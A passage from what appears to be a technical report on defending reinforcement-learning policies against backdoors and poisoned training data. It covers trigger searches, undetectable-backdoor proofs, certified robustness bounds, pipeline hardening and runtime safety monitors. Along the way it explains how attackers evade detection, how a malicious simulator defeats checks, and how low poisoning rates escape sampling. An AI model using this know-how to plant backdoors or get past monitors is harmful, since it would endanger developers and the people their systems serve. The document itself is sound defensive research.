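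False alarms would also be a problem. If an attacker shows the trigger in one of every 10,000 episodes, a detector with these error rates raises about 300 false alarms for every real one. An operator who has to take over a car unnecessarily that often will probably switch the detector off.

Another approach is to train a separate program to recognise backdoored policies. According to Vyas and colleagues, a US government challenge called TrojAI supplied 300 agents for developing and testing such programs. Few developers would have the resources to train hundreds of clean and backdoored versions of their own policy.

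### Training an opponent to find the trigger

In competitive games, a defender can search for the trigger by playing against the suspect policy. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps that policy fixed and trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the policy's, so the opponent learns whatever behaviour makes the policy do badly.

The opponent acts for 10 steps against a two-legged robot or 40 against a four-legged one, then stands still for 50 more because a triggered agent may take dozens of steps to fail. If the two-legged robot falls, or the four-legged one's return is abnormally low, the defender treats the opponent's moves as a possible trigger.

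Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of robot and game. They repeated the search under 500 different starting conditions and counted an agent as infected if any search succeeded. This identified every backdoored agent and found no trigger in any clean one. Repetition was essential because, in the hardest case, a single search succeeded only 11.6 per cent of the time. If the searches were independent, at least one of 40 would find such a backdoor about 99 per cent of the time.

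To repair the policy, the researchers collected games in which the trigger had worked and replaced the agent's bad actions with better ones. They then trained the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal games. The repaired agents had a win rate at least 3 per cent higher than agents fine-tuned with the BACKDOORL researchers' method. Unlike the search, the repair requires the policy's weights.

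Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how PolicyCleanse worked. This attacker's agents escaped detection in all four games, but evading the defence made the trigger at least 19.6 per cent less effective. In three games, the triggered agents failed hardly more often than clean ones, and in all four they took 14 to 59 per cent longer to fail than agents with the original backdoor. The researchers acknowledge that a more advanced attack might avoid detection without losing strength.

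### Plan2Cleanse: searching instead of training

The *Plan2Cleanse* researchers replaced the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method known from programs that play Go. The search builds a tree of possible event sequences, such as an opponent's moves. In each round, it follows a promising branch, adds a new move and simulates what happens next. It scores the sequence by the suspect policy's reversed rewards:

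score = −(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Sequences that hurt the policy more get higher scores, and the search spends more time on their branches. Each branch takes the score of its highest-scoring continuation, because one working trigger is enough. A robot's moves are continuous, so the search can't list them all. It sometimes samples a move at random and otherwise picks one close to the best move found so far. The defender then replays the highest-scoring sequences to check that they reliably make the policy fail.

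*Plan2Cleanse* compares this search with PolicyCleanse and with random moves. The test robots play a racing game. In the radio network, the policy assigns phones to base stations and controls transmission power, and one malicious device sends the trigger through its signal measurements. The researchers grouped the radio backdoors by how readily they responded to the trigger. The table shows the share of 500 starting conditions from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

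| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two-legged robot) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Radio network, responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Radio network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio network, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse's largest gain over PolicyCleanse was 61.4 percentage points, for the radio backdoors that seldom responded. The success rates are for single searches, which a defender can repeat. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a defender would need 4 attempts with Plan2Cleanse and 36 with PolicyCleanse for a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. However, the PolicyCleanse results varied so widely around their 12.1 per cent average that the method may have failed to find some backdoors in any attempt.

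Plan2Cleanse also needed fewer simulated steps than PolicyCleanse to find a trigger, averaging 46 compared with 765 in Humanoid and 384 compared with 1,296 in Ant. The researchers acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers because it doesn't cover every sequence.

#### Repair by replanning

Plan2Cleanse overrides some of the policy's actions after deployment without changing the network. When an opponent's move resembles one from a known trigger, the system pauses the policy and simulates the next few steps for the policy's own action and many slightly altered versions of it. It then carries out the action with the highest predicted return. The policy resumes control when the danger has passed.

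In Humanoid, Plan2Cleanse's replanning raised the backdoored agent's win rate against the trigger from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, while PolicyCleanse raised it only to 39.7 per cent. But a clean agent won 47.0 per cent of its games, so replanning probably improved the agent's play in general as well as countering the backdoor. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving the clean agent the same planner. In Ant, PolicyCleanse had a higher win rate (40.3 per cent) than Plan2Cleanse (31.3 per cent).

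In the radio network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the clean policy's 12.1. Replanning can't help against a trigger that the earlier search missed, because the system wouldn't flag the opponent's moves as dangerous.

#### The need for a simulator

The defender doesn't need the policy's weights or clean data, but does need a simulator to search for triggers and to replan. Replanning also requires setting the simulator to the current situation and predicting what other agents will do next, which is straightforward in a game but much harder on a public road.

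The researchers argue that the method can tolerate a moderately inaccurate simulator because it looks only a few steps ahead. This is plausible, but their robustness tests made the rewards noisy or sparse and did not introduce errors into the simulated physics.

Speed also limits replanning. Each replanned action in Humanoid takes about 2,000 simulated steps. The much simpler radio task needs 50 steps per action, which took a desktop computer with a graphics card 26 milliseconds on average. Control loops in these radio networks run at intervals from 10 milliseconds to a second, so replanning would be too slow for the fastest of them.

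### Does a low return prove that there is a backdoor?

A search for moves that make a policy fail can also find ordinary weaknesses. A robot without a backdoor might fall because its opponent pushed it or did something the robot had never seen in training. The defender needs a rule to distinguish such failures from those caused by a backdoor.

*Plan2Cleanse* uses a different rule in each task to decide what counts as a trigger. A Humanoid trigger must make the robot fall. An Ant trigger must reduce the return far below what 500 random sequences produce. In the radio network, the malicious device must break another device's connection even though the signal had been stable. Under these rules, the search found no triggers in clean policies, and the triggers it found in backdoored policies were more similar to the planted ones than normal behaviour was.

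PolicyCleanse found no triggers in clean agents, but the clean and backdoored agents differed in more than the backdoor. Guo and colleagues gave every backdoored agent an LSTM and trained it by imitation. In three of the four games, the clean agents had simpler networks without memory. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the network design or training method. A better control would be an LSTM trained by imitation on clean games alone.

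Two results suggest that backdoored agents can be fragile in general. In PolicyCleanse's humanoid Sumo game, even an untrained opponent's moves often made a backdoored agent fail. Guo and colleagues suspect that these agents had adapted too closely to normal opponents. In the Ant race, random moves made the agent fail from 58.6 per cent of starting conditions, almost as often as PolicyCleanse did. In both cases, the defender may have found a side effect of the attack rather than the trigger.

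A robot that falls over when another robot waves its arm is unsafe to deploy, whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary weakness. But the developer's next step depends on the cause. More training may fix an ordinary weakness, but a backdoor means that somebody has compromised the supplier or the training system, and other policies from the same source may have one too.

The opposite error, missing a real backdoor, is harder to deal with. A backdoor may do what its attacker wants without reducing the return much, for example by making a recommender system favour one seller. A search guided by low returns would probably miss it. *Plan2Cleanse* points out that a defender can define other kinds of harm for the search to look for, but the defender then has to guess what the attacker wants.

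The Atari version of Plan2Cleanse doesn't rely on the return. It divides each frame into 49 squares, covers them one at a time and records which square changes the policy's action. The researchers ran it on frames, 10 per cent of which already contained the trigger. These tests show that the method can locate a patch an attacker is already showing, but not that it can discover one before deployment.

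### When the simulator belongs to the attacker

Every defence described so far depends on something the developer has to trust:

| Defence | Policy weights | Clean data | Simulator | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace projection | No | Yes | No | No |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | For retraining | Yes |
| SHINE | Yes | No | For retraining | Yes |
| Neuron activations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PolicyCleanse | For repair | Normal games, for repair | Yes | For repair |
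| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | Yes | No |

Developers often collect clean data by running the policy in the simulator they used for training. If an attacker supplied that simulator, as in the Daze attack, that data can contain the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 12,000 observations would include about 120 triggered ones. The projection method might then treat the trigger as normal variation and fail to remove it.

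The neuron detector might work better at this rate. If the trigger makes a neuron respond more strongly than it ever does otherwise, the triggered observations fill the top 1 per cent of that neuron's readings, and the 98th percentile is still a clean value. If the simulator inserted the trigger into 3 per cent of observations, the normal range would include some triggered readings, and the detector would miss more attacks.

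A search for low returns, such as Plan2Cleanse, could also fail if the defender ran it in Daze's simulator. That simulator cancels the target action after a trigger, so the defender might show the policy the right trigger and see almost no loss. The defender needs observations from real equipment or from another supplier's simulator, but a new robot may have neither.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

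Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) are undetectable. In their first construction, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. A tester who can submit inputs and see the answers has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

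This result also applies to a policy that chooses one of several actions from an observation, because such a policy is a classifier. Running it in a simulator amounts to submitting inputs and seeing the outputs, so no method that relies only on such runs, including Plan2Cleanse, can be guaranteed to find every possible backdoor.

The proof doesn't show that the backdoors described in this report are undetectable. The attacker in the proof builds the classifier, as a malicious contractor could, whereas an attacker who only poisons data or rewards has to rely on what the network learns. The backdoor in the proof also requires a signature to reach the policy exactly as the attacker wrote it. That would be difficult through a camera, where light and distance change the pixels, but easier for a policy that reads digital records, such as an automated network defender.

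Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which even a tester who reads all the weights and training data can't find the backdoor. The proof applies to particular types of network in which some layers keep their random starting values. DQN and PPO normally adjust every layer, so it doesn't cover the policies they produce. It is an open question whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well in such a policy.

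Even an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. A developer who distrusts a supplier can discard the policy and train a new one from scratch on a trusted system, without knowing whether the old one had a backdoor.

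## Which learning methods come with guarantees against poisoned data?

Retraining a suspect policy from scratch removes a backdoor only if the new training data are clean. A developer who can't be sure of that can choose a learning method that tolerates some false data. Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee for such methods. A return bound limits how much return the agent can lose to poisoning. An action certificate shows that poisoning has not changed what the policy does in a particular state. Each guarantee covers poisoning only up to a maximum amount, called its budget.

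### How much return can an attacker take away?

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that learns over many episodes of H steps each. An attacker corrupts C of the episodes and can set their rewards and transitions to anything. Before each episode, the attacker sees the agent's policy and the full history so far. The agent doesn't know C or which episodes are corrupted.

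Ordinary learners can fail badly even when C is small. Many choose whichever action could still turn out best, given the evidence. If the attacker makes the best action look worthless in the first few episodes, such a learner may stop trying it and never discover the mistake.

Lykouris and colleagues' method runs several learners side by side. The first uses about half of the episodes, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If the attacker corrupts eight episodes, the third learner receives only one of them on average. Learners with less data learn more slowly but are less affected by corrupted episodes, so the method uses them to rule out bad actions and restricts the faster learners to the rest.

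The guarantee limits the agent's regret, the total return it loses during training compared with the best policy. With S states, A actions and T steps in all, the bound has roughly this form, leaving out constants and logarithms:

regret ≤ (C + 1) × [ √(SAT) + AS(C + S) ] × (a power of H)

If C stays fixed and training lasts four times as long, the main term doubles, so the average loss per episode halves. If C doubles, the main term doubles and the C² term quadruples. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) puts the largest share of corruption this method tolerates at about 1/√T, or 0.1 per cent when T is a million, ignoring constants.

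The bound describes how losses grow but is of little use for predicting their size. In a task with 100 states, two actions, a million ten-step episodes and a reward of at most 1 per step, the agent can't lose more than 10 million. With every hidden constant set to 1 and a single corrupted episode, the full formula allows a loss more than a thousand times larger than that.

The budget is also measured in episodes, whereas papers on attacks usually count steps. The initial limit for SleeperNets in Breakout was 0.03 per cent of steps. An attacker who altered that share of steps at random would affect about 26 per cent of 1,000-step episodes, far more than the theory allows.

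Some loss of reward is unavoidable, because in each corrupted episode the attacker can reward only the actions the agent is least likely to choose. Lykouris and colleagues show that this makes any agent lose a total of about C × H, where C is the number of corrupted episodes and H is the number of steps in each. With 1,000 corrupted episodes of ten steps, the loss can be about 10,000.

Their own bound was above this minimum, which left room for improvement. They note that Wei and Luo later proved a bound that grows with the square root of the number of changes in the environment. Each corrupted episode counts as two changes, so 100 corrupted episodes multiply the loss by about 14 instead of 100. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) also proves a bound in which corruption appears under a square root.

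*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) covers an attacker who corrupts a fixed share of all episodes, however long training lasts. Its method works if the values in the task are weighted sums of known features. The paper also proves that, even with unlimited data, no algorithm can reliably keep its loss relative to the best policy below an amount proportional to that share.

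Suppose action B always gives a reward of 0.5, while action A gives a reward of 1 in either 51 or 49 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. An attacker who alters 2 per cent of episodes can make the 51 per cent case produce the same records as the 49 per cent case. The agent can't tell which case it is in, so it will sometimes choose the wrong action and lose an average of 0.01 per episode. More data doesn't help, because the attacker alters the same share of it.

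### Bounds for recorded data

Offline learning is harder to protect. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that an offline method generally can't handle corruption unless it is given the corrupted share of the data in advance. Lykouris and colleagues' agent doesn't need to be told the amount of corruption, because it keeps collecting new episodes in which the cautious learners can check the faster ones. An offline agent gets no new episodes, so its developer has to guess how many records are false, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low.

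Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure corruption by its total over all steps, ζ. Their method gives less weight to records for which its estimates are more uncertain. In linear problems, corruption adds a loss proportional to ζd/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of episodes. This is the best possible rate.

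With d = 10 features, n = 10,000 episodes and ζ = 100, ζd/n is 0.1. Adding 90,000 clean episodes reduces it to 0.01. If the attacker corrupts the new episodes at the same rate, ζ rises to 1,000 and ζd/n stays at 0.1. The method requires a known ζ and data with enough examples of what a good policy would do.

### Working backwards from altered rewards

A developer who knows what kind of attack to expect can sometimes do better. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that makes a target policy the best by some margin. For any set of true rewards, there is exactly one such change. The defender can therefore work out which true rewards could have led to the poisoned ones and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across those possibilities.

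In the earlier one-state task, where the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, the smallest attack, measured by the sum of squared changes, makes the rewards appear to be 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. A defender who knows the attacker's margin is 0.1 notices that the two rewards differ by exactly that amount. The rewards could be genuine, or the attacker could have lowered A's and raised B's by the same unknown amount.

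The safest policy is to choose each action half the time. The average of the two rewards is 0.5 whatever the attacker added and subtracted, so this policy earns 0.5 per step. An undefended agent would choose B and earn nothing.

The paper considers defenders with different knowledge of the margin, but its guarantee holds only if the attacker makes the smallest change that achieves their goal. An attacker who expects this defence can make a larger change, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

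### Offline methods tested on corrupted data

Other researchers have built and tested offline methods for coping with corrupted data. The method in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) gives less weight to records that fit its predictions poorly and replaces suspect values with predicted ones. It also randomly blanks out parts of the network's internal representation during training. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to repair the dataset before training.

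ADG's main tests corrupt 30 per cent of the data, as do those in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), and both use random and adversarial corruption. Random corruption can add noise in proportion to each reading's standard deviation. If a robot's recorded speed has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, noise at a scale of 1 can shift it by up to 2 metres per second. For adversarial corruption, the researchers train an agent on the data and then calculate the changes that would harm it most. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) also corrupts the experience an agent collects after offline training.

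The best method can depend on the amount of corruption. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the actions with random ones when collecting the data. On a task with a cube, its new method had the highest success rate at all three levels. On a maze task, the existing method ReBRAC did better at 20 and 30 per cent, and the new method was ahead at 40 per cent.

These tests involve far more corruption than the proven bounds allow, but they cover only particular kinds of damage, and an attacker can choose another. The corruption also contains no triggers, so the results are not evidence that these methods weaken backdoors. A method that discounts surprising records might do so, because the target action is surprising until the network has learned the trigger.

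### COPA: letting 50 policies vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certificates against general poisoning in offline reinforcement learning that a developer can calculate in practice. COPA splits the recorded episodes, or trajectories, into parts, trains a separate policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. It assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's content, using the sum of all its pixel values for Atari games. A false trajectory therefore enters only one part, and the other trajectories stay in theirs.

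Suppose that 31 of 50 policies vote to brake, 18 vote to accelerate and one votes to turn. An attacker who adds or removes six trajectories can affect at most six policies. If all six switch from braking to accelerating, braking still wins by 25 votes to 24. With a seventh change, accelerating can win by 25 to 24. In general, the number of changes the decision can survive is

K = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

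If ties go to the runner-up, the winner needs one extra vote, which doesn't change the answer here.

Altering an existing trajectory counts as two changes because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may enter another, so a budget of six covers only three altered trajectories.

The certificate covers the worst case, in which one false trajectory gives the attacker complete control over the policy trained on the part of the data that contains it. In the Atari game Freeway, each of the 50 parts contained about 2,400 trajectories, so one false trajectory would seldom have that much influence. Seven changes could overturn the vote in the example, but a real attacker might need many more.

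Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games and a driving simulator called Highway. The table gives results for DQN, with the tolerated changes averaged over the steps of an episode.

| Environment | Return of one ordinary policy | Return of 50 voting policies | Average changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 |

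The ordinary policy's Breakout score varied so much between runs that it is uncertain how much voting lowers the score in that game. With 50 policies, a decision can be guaranteed against at most 25 changed trajectories, even if the vote is unanimous. That is 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset. Splitting the data into more parts raises the limit but gives each policy less to learn from.

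The averages also obscure weaker protection at critical moments. In Breakout, the policies are more likely to disagree as the ball approaches the paddle, so fewer changes can overturn the vote. Wu and colleagues tried combining votes from several recent steps. In one of their examples, six policies split three to three at the current step, so a single change could reverse the decision. Over the last seven steps, the vote was 36 to 6, and the decision could survive two changes.

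Counting past votes suits Freeway, where the right action is usually the same as a moment ago. In Breakout and Highway, the agent has to change direction quickly. Counting votes from the last four steps cut the Breakout score from 60.3 to 15.0 and the Highway score from 29.1 to 13.4.

COPA can also certify a minimum return. It finds every action that the poisoned vote could produce at each step, follows all the resulting paths, and uses the lowest total reward as the minimum. This works only if the environment isn't random. The number of paths also grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

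### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these restrictions on the environment by using differential privacy, which was originally designed to stop published results from revealing too much about any one person's record. The developer adds random noise to each training update so that no small group of records can influence the policy much. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies this way for each setting.

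Their return bound has the form

return with poisoned data ≥ e^(−ε) × (return with clean data − bδ)

Here b is the highest possible return. The numbers ε and δ measure how far the permitted changes can shift the probability of any training result, so a larger budget means a larger ε. If the return with clean data is 80, b is 100, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the average return after poisoning is at least 48. The bound also applies to random environments and continuous actions, which COPA can't handle.

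For games with a fixed set of actions, Liu and colleagues also used the policies' votes to certify individual actions. They ran COPA on their own datasets for comparison. The table gives results for DQN.

| Game | Training method | Ordinary return | Average trajectory changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
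| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

On Freeway, the noisy policies tolerated about six times as many changes as COPA at a similar return. On Breakout, the difference in tolerance at a similar return was only one trajectory. More noise raised the tolerance there but lowered the score by about 30 per cent. With C51, another learning algorithm, the same noise level cut the Breakout score from 389.3 to 102.7.

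The paper's comparison with COPA exaggerates the improvement. Liu and colleagues report that their Freeway policy keeps at least half its return with up to 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. But their dataset has 976 trajectories, so a single one is already 0.1 per cent, while the COPA figure fits the original dataset of 121,892. These percentages correspond to about 70 and 10 poisoned trajectories, which is still a clear sevenfold improvement, though far smaller than the nine-hundredfold difference between the percentages.

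Certificates of this kind usually assume that the attacker alters the dataset once, before training. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate certificates for attackers who watch the learner and adapt, such as a dishonest user who keeps giving feedback.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certification to language models. One of its certificates gives the smallest number of training examples an attacker must corrupt to change any token of a response. The paper also certifies tool calls by language-model agents when 0.5 per cent of the training data is poisoned.

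### Does a guarantee cover a backdoor?

A backdoored policy can satisfy a bound on return, because a policy that errs only when triggered loses no return when the trigger is absent. Even a proof that poisoning can't reduce that return at all wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

The regret bounds have the same gap, because only corrupted episodes contain the trigger and the bounds already allow for losing everything in those episodes. The agent can therefore meet the bounds without learning the right action for states that clean episodes don't reach. Return bounds are more relevant to policy-replacement attacks, but an attacker may stay within them if the target policy loses only a few per cent of the return.

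An action certificate can cover a triggered state because it applies to whatever observation the policy receives. It also works when the developer has only the suspect data. Suppose an image contains a trigger unknown to the developer, and COPA's policies vote 31 to 18 to brake. If the attacker made at most six changes to the dataset, policies trained on the clean version would also have chosen to brake. The certificate doesn't show that braking is right, since a clean policy may also react badly to a strange image.

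Certified budgets are far smaller than the amount of poisoning in published offline attacks. BAFFLE altered 200,000 of 2 million records on Hopper. The highest average budget that Liu and colleagues certified for changes to single steps was 160, on Freeway, also with a dataset of 2 million. The tasks differ, but BAFFLE changed more than a thousand times as many records as that budget covers. An attack that exceeds the budget may still fail, but the certificate no longer rules out its success. Current certificates are therefore more useful against someone who contributes a few episodes to a large dataset than against the dataset's publisher.

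Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on COPA if an attacker can change many trajectories or the training algorithm itself. A malicious simulator can easily change more trajectories than COPA's guarantee covers. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, a 1,000-step episode contains about ten triggered steps, so each of COPA's 50 parts would contain the trigger many times. All 50 policies could learn the same backdoor and vote unanimously for the target action. COPA would then certify that action against 25 further changes, the most it can certify.

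## How can developers protect training and limit the damage?

Certificates and trigger searches fail when the attacker controls the simulator or most of the data. Developers therefore need to make the training process harder for attackers to access and prepare for a backdoored policy that gets past their defenses.

### Closing the entry points

No single measure protects every entry point:

| Measure | Entry points it protects | What can still get through |
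|---|---|---|
| Isolated training machines | Stored experience, reward calculation | Malicious software that the developer installs |
| Code review and digital signatures | Simulators, library components | Malicious code that reviewers miss |
| Approved dataset sources | Recorded datasets | False records from an approved source |
| Rewards computed separately | Reward calculation | Correct rewards for falsified states |
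| Tamper-evident logs | Stored experience | Records that were already false when logged |
| Training in-house | Contractors | Attacks on the developer's own system |

In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues advise developers to isolate their training systems so that they are hard for outsiders to reach. Isolation is the most direct protection against outer-loop attacks, which need access to stored experience. In the Ray campaigns, attackers would have found it much harder to reach a cluster that accepted jobs only from a private network.

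Developers can also isolate the simulator by running it as a separate program that has no network access and can't read the learner's memory. A malicious simulator could then only receive actions and return states. That is still enough for Daze, but not for attacks that have to read or change rewards.

A digital signature confirms that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. It protects against an intruder who swaps the file on a download site, but not against a simulator's author, who can sign a malicious version. For that case, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because developers can inspect the code, but warn that inspection is "not infallible". Reviewers should also build the program from the source code they have read, since a ready-made download may contain different code.

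For shared datasets, a developer can record who contributed each episode and limit how many each contributor may add, which makes certificates more useful. In COPA's Freeway test, the average decision tolerated about 17 changes, so a limit of 16 episodes per contributor would keep one dishonest person below that average. However, some decisions tolerated fewer changes, and an attacker with several accounts could exceed the limit.

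Recalculating rewards catches more tampering than checking their range. Suppose an intruder changes a stored reward from 0 to 1 in a task where both values are normal. The false reward passes a range check, but a second machine that applies the reward formula to its own copy of the original states and actions gets 0. Daze would pass both checks because its rewards are genuine.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry has to change all the later ones, and a separate machine that keeps the latest fingerprint will expose the change. The log has to record the data the learner used. In the DQN experiments with Q-Incept, the attacker altered records as the learner drew them from the buffer, so a log made when they entered the buffer would not have shown the changes.

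### Replaying recorded actions

A developer can also test whether the recorded experience could have happened. The replay and two-simulator checks below are based on reasoning about how the attacks work, not on experimental results.

1. During training, save the simulator's full state at each step, along with the observation, action, reward and next state that the learner uses.
2. Pick some of these steps at random.
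3. Load each saved state into a trusted copy of the simulator and carry out the recorded action.
4. Compare the observation, reward and next state with the record.

In the start-state example, a record edited by Q-Incept shows the trigger, the action "stop", a reward of 1 and an episode that continues. The trusted simulator shows the start state without the trigger, gives no reward for stopping and ends the episode. The two differ because the agent never took the recorded action.

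The saved states also need protection, because an attacker who can change both the states and the records may be able to make them agree. The check requires a simulator, so it can't test hospital records or a robot's real-world experience.

### Running the same actions in two simulators

If the attacker supplied the simulator, replaying the actions in another copy may reproduce the attack. The developer then needs a second simulator from an independent source.

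The developer sets the second simulator to the positions and speeds in a recorded state and gives it the action that the policy chose. After one step, the developer compares the two resulting states. The developer resets the second simulator before every comparison because small differences between physics programs would otherwise add up.

Suppose a robot chooses to keep driving at 0.5 metres per second, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. An honest simulator moves it 5 centimetres. If the robot has just responded to a trigger with Daze's target action, the malicious simulator leaves it where it is. If the robot ignored the trigger, the malicious simulator moves it according to a random action. Either difference should stand out if the two simulators normally agree to within a few millimetres.

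The developer should run this check on records from the real training run. A malicious simulator could detect a short, separate test and return correct results until it ended. The two simulators must also be independent, because two products that share a corrupted physics library could produce the same false result.

### How many steps should a developer check?

If an attacker alters a share β of the steps at random, the probability that n randomly chosen steps include at least one altered step is

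1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 3/β:

| Poisoning rate (β) | Steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |

Q-Incept and Daze succeeded in several Atari games with a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, and SleeperNets lowered the rate to 0.001 per cent in Breakout. The Daze experiments on Qbert ran for 15 million steps. Checking 1,000 steps would cover less than 0.01 per cent of a run that long, and checking 300,000 would cover 2 per cent.

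These figures hold only if the check recognises every altered step it examines. If it recognises only half, the developer has to check twice as many steps.

Rathbun and colleagues argue that training in hundreds or thousands of simulations at once makes it hard to scan for malicious behaviour. This is true for a person watching the simulations, but it is less of a problem for random sampling, because the number of checks needed depends on the poisoning rate, not the length of the run. Larger runs would make detection harder if the attacker needed only a fixed number of poisoned steps, because the poisoning rate would fall as the run grew.

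Checking more steps from early in training can catch more poisoning than sampling steps at random. Daze makes the agent move at random less often as the agent learns the target action, so early training contains more of these altered steps. SleeperNets also poisons more steps before the agent has learned the backdoor. Developers should still sample the rest of training, since an attacker may know about the early checks and poison later steps instead.

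### False alarms from randomness

A simulator that nobody has tampered with can also produce mismatches. In the intersection task used to test Daze, the other robot drives straight on half the time and turns right the other half. If the replay picks the direction at random again, it won't match the record half the time.

Simulators usually generate random events from a starting number called a seed. If the developer records the seed and the state of the random-number generator, an identical copy of the simulator can repeat the same events. A different simulator usually can't, so the developer has to record each random event or run the step many times to see which outcomes are possible. Repeated runs make it easier for an attacker to choose a false outcome that is possible but unlikely.

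Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when poisoning is rare. Suppose the check wrongly flags one honest step in 1,000. If 0.3 per cent of steps are poisoned, 1,000 checks would produce about three real alarms and one false one. If only 0.001 per cent are poisoned, 300,000 checks would produce about three real alarms and 300 false ones.

Domain randomisation, which varies simulator conditions such as friction, lighting and sensor noise, makes the problem worse. Some developers also randomly change the agent's actions. Rathbun and colleagues found that bright objects made part of their physical depth camera's image read zero. Developers may have good reason to simulate this fault, but the simulated fault could also hide a trigger.

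A developer can reduce this ambiguity by adding the variations in separate, reviewed code and recording every change. The second simulator can then apply the same friction, noise and action changes, so fewer differences are left unexplained. Switching the variations off for the test is less reliable, because malicious code could switch itself off at the same time.

Examining several alarms together may reveal more than examining a single alarm. Disagreements between physics programs that no attack caused will probably cluster around collisions and other difficult movements, whereas Daze's cancelled actions all follow the same trigger and fall close to the same target action. Rathbun and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations, but expect it to be difficult to do this with few false alarms.

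### Limiting a policy after deployment

Safeguards outside the policy can limit the damage from a backdoor that the earlier checks miss. The simplest is a limit on actions, such as a maximum speed for a robot or a list of commands that a software agent may run. In the Hugging Face break-in, access controls blocked many, but not all, attempts to reach credentials.

Action limits don't help when the target action is normal. In the physical test of Daze on the Fetch robot, the robot accelerated forward with or without the trigger, but with the trigger it also turned left almost all the time. Each command was within the permitted range, and the robot sometimes needed to turn left to do its job.

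An independent monitor can judge whether an action is safe in the current situation. The training code for the intersection task already penalised the robot for coming within 0.6 metres of the other one. A developer could turn a similar rule into an emergency stop, with its own distance sensor. The stopping distance, from speed v with braking deceleration b and a delay of t seconds, is

vt + v²/(2b)

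The robot needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, given a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared. A monitor that waited until an obstacle was 0.6 metres away would act too late. If the obstacle is also moving towards the robot, the monitor has to act even earlier.

The monitor also needs a fallback controller, a simpler program that takes over when the monitor rejects the policy's action. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Google and DeepMind, 2018) describes an example from Google's data centres, where a deployed learned controller chose cooling settings every five minutes. The cloud system checked each setting against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checked it again. Operators could take over at any time, and ordinary control rules served as a backup.

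This shows that such safeguards can work in routine operation, but it did not test them against a backdoor. Cooling also changes slowly, which leaves time for checks and for a person to step in. In a car, the fallback has to act within a fraction of a second, and braking may be dangerous in fast traffic.

Inaction is harder to catch because doing nothing is usually allowed. It was the target action in the CAGE-2 network-defence task. To catch it, a monitor would have to detect infected machines independently and raise an alarm if the policy left one alone for too long. An attacker may even want the fallback to take over, for example to halt every robot in a warehouse.

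### PNAct: a backdoor in safety training

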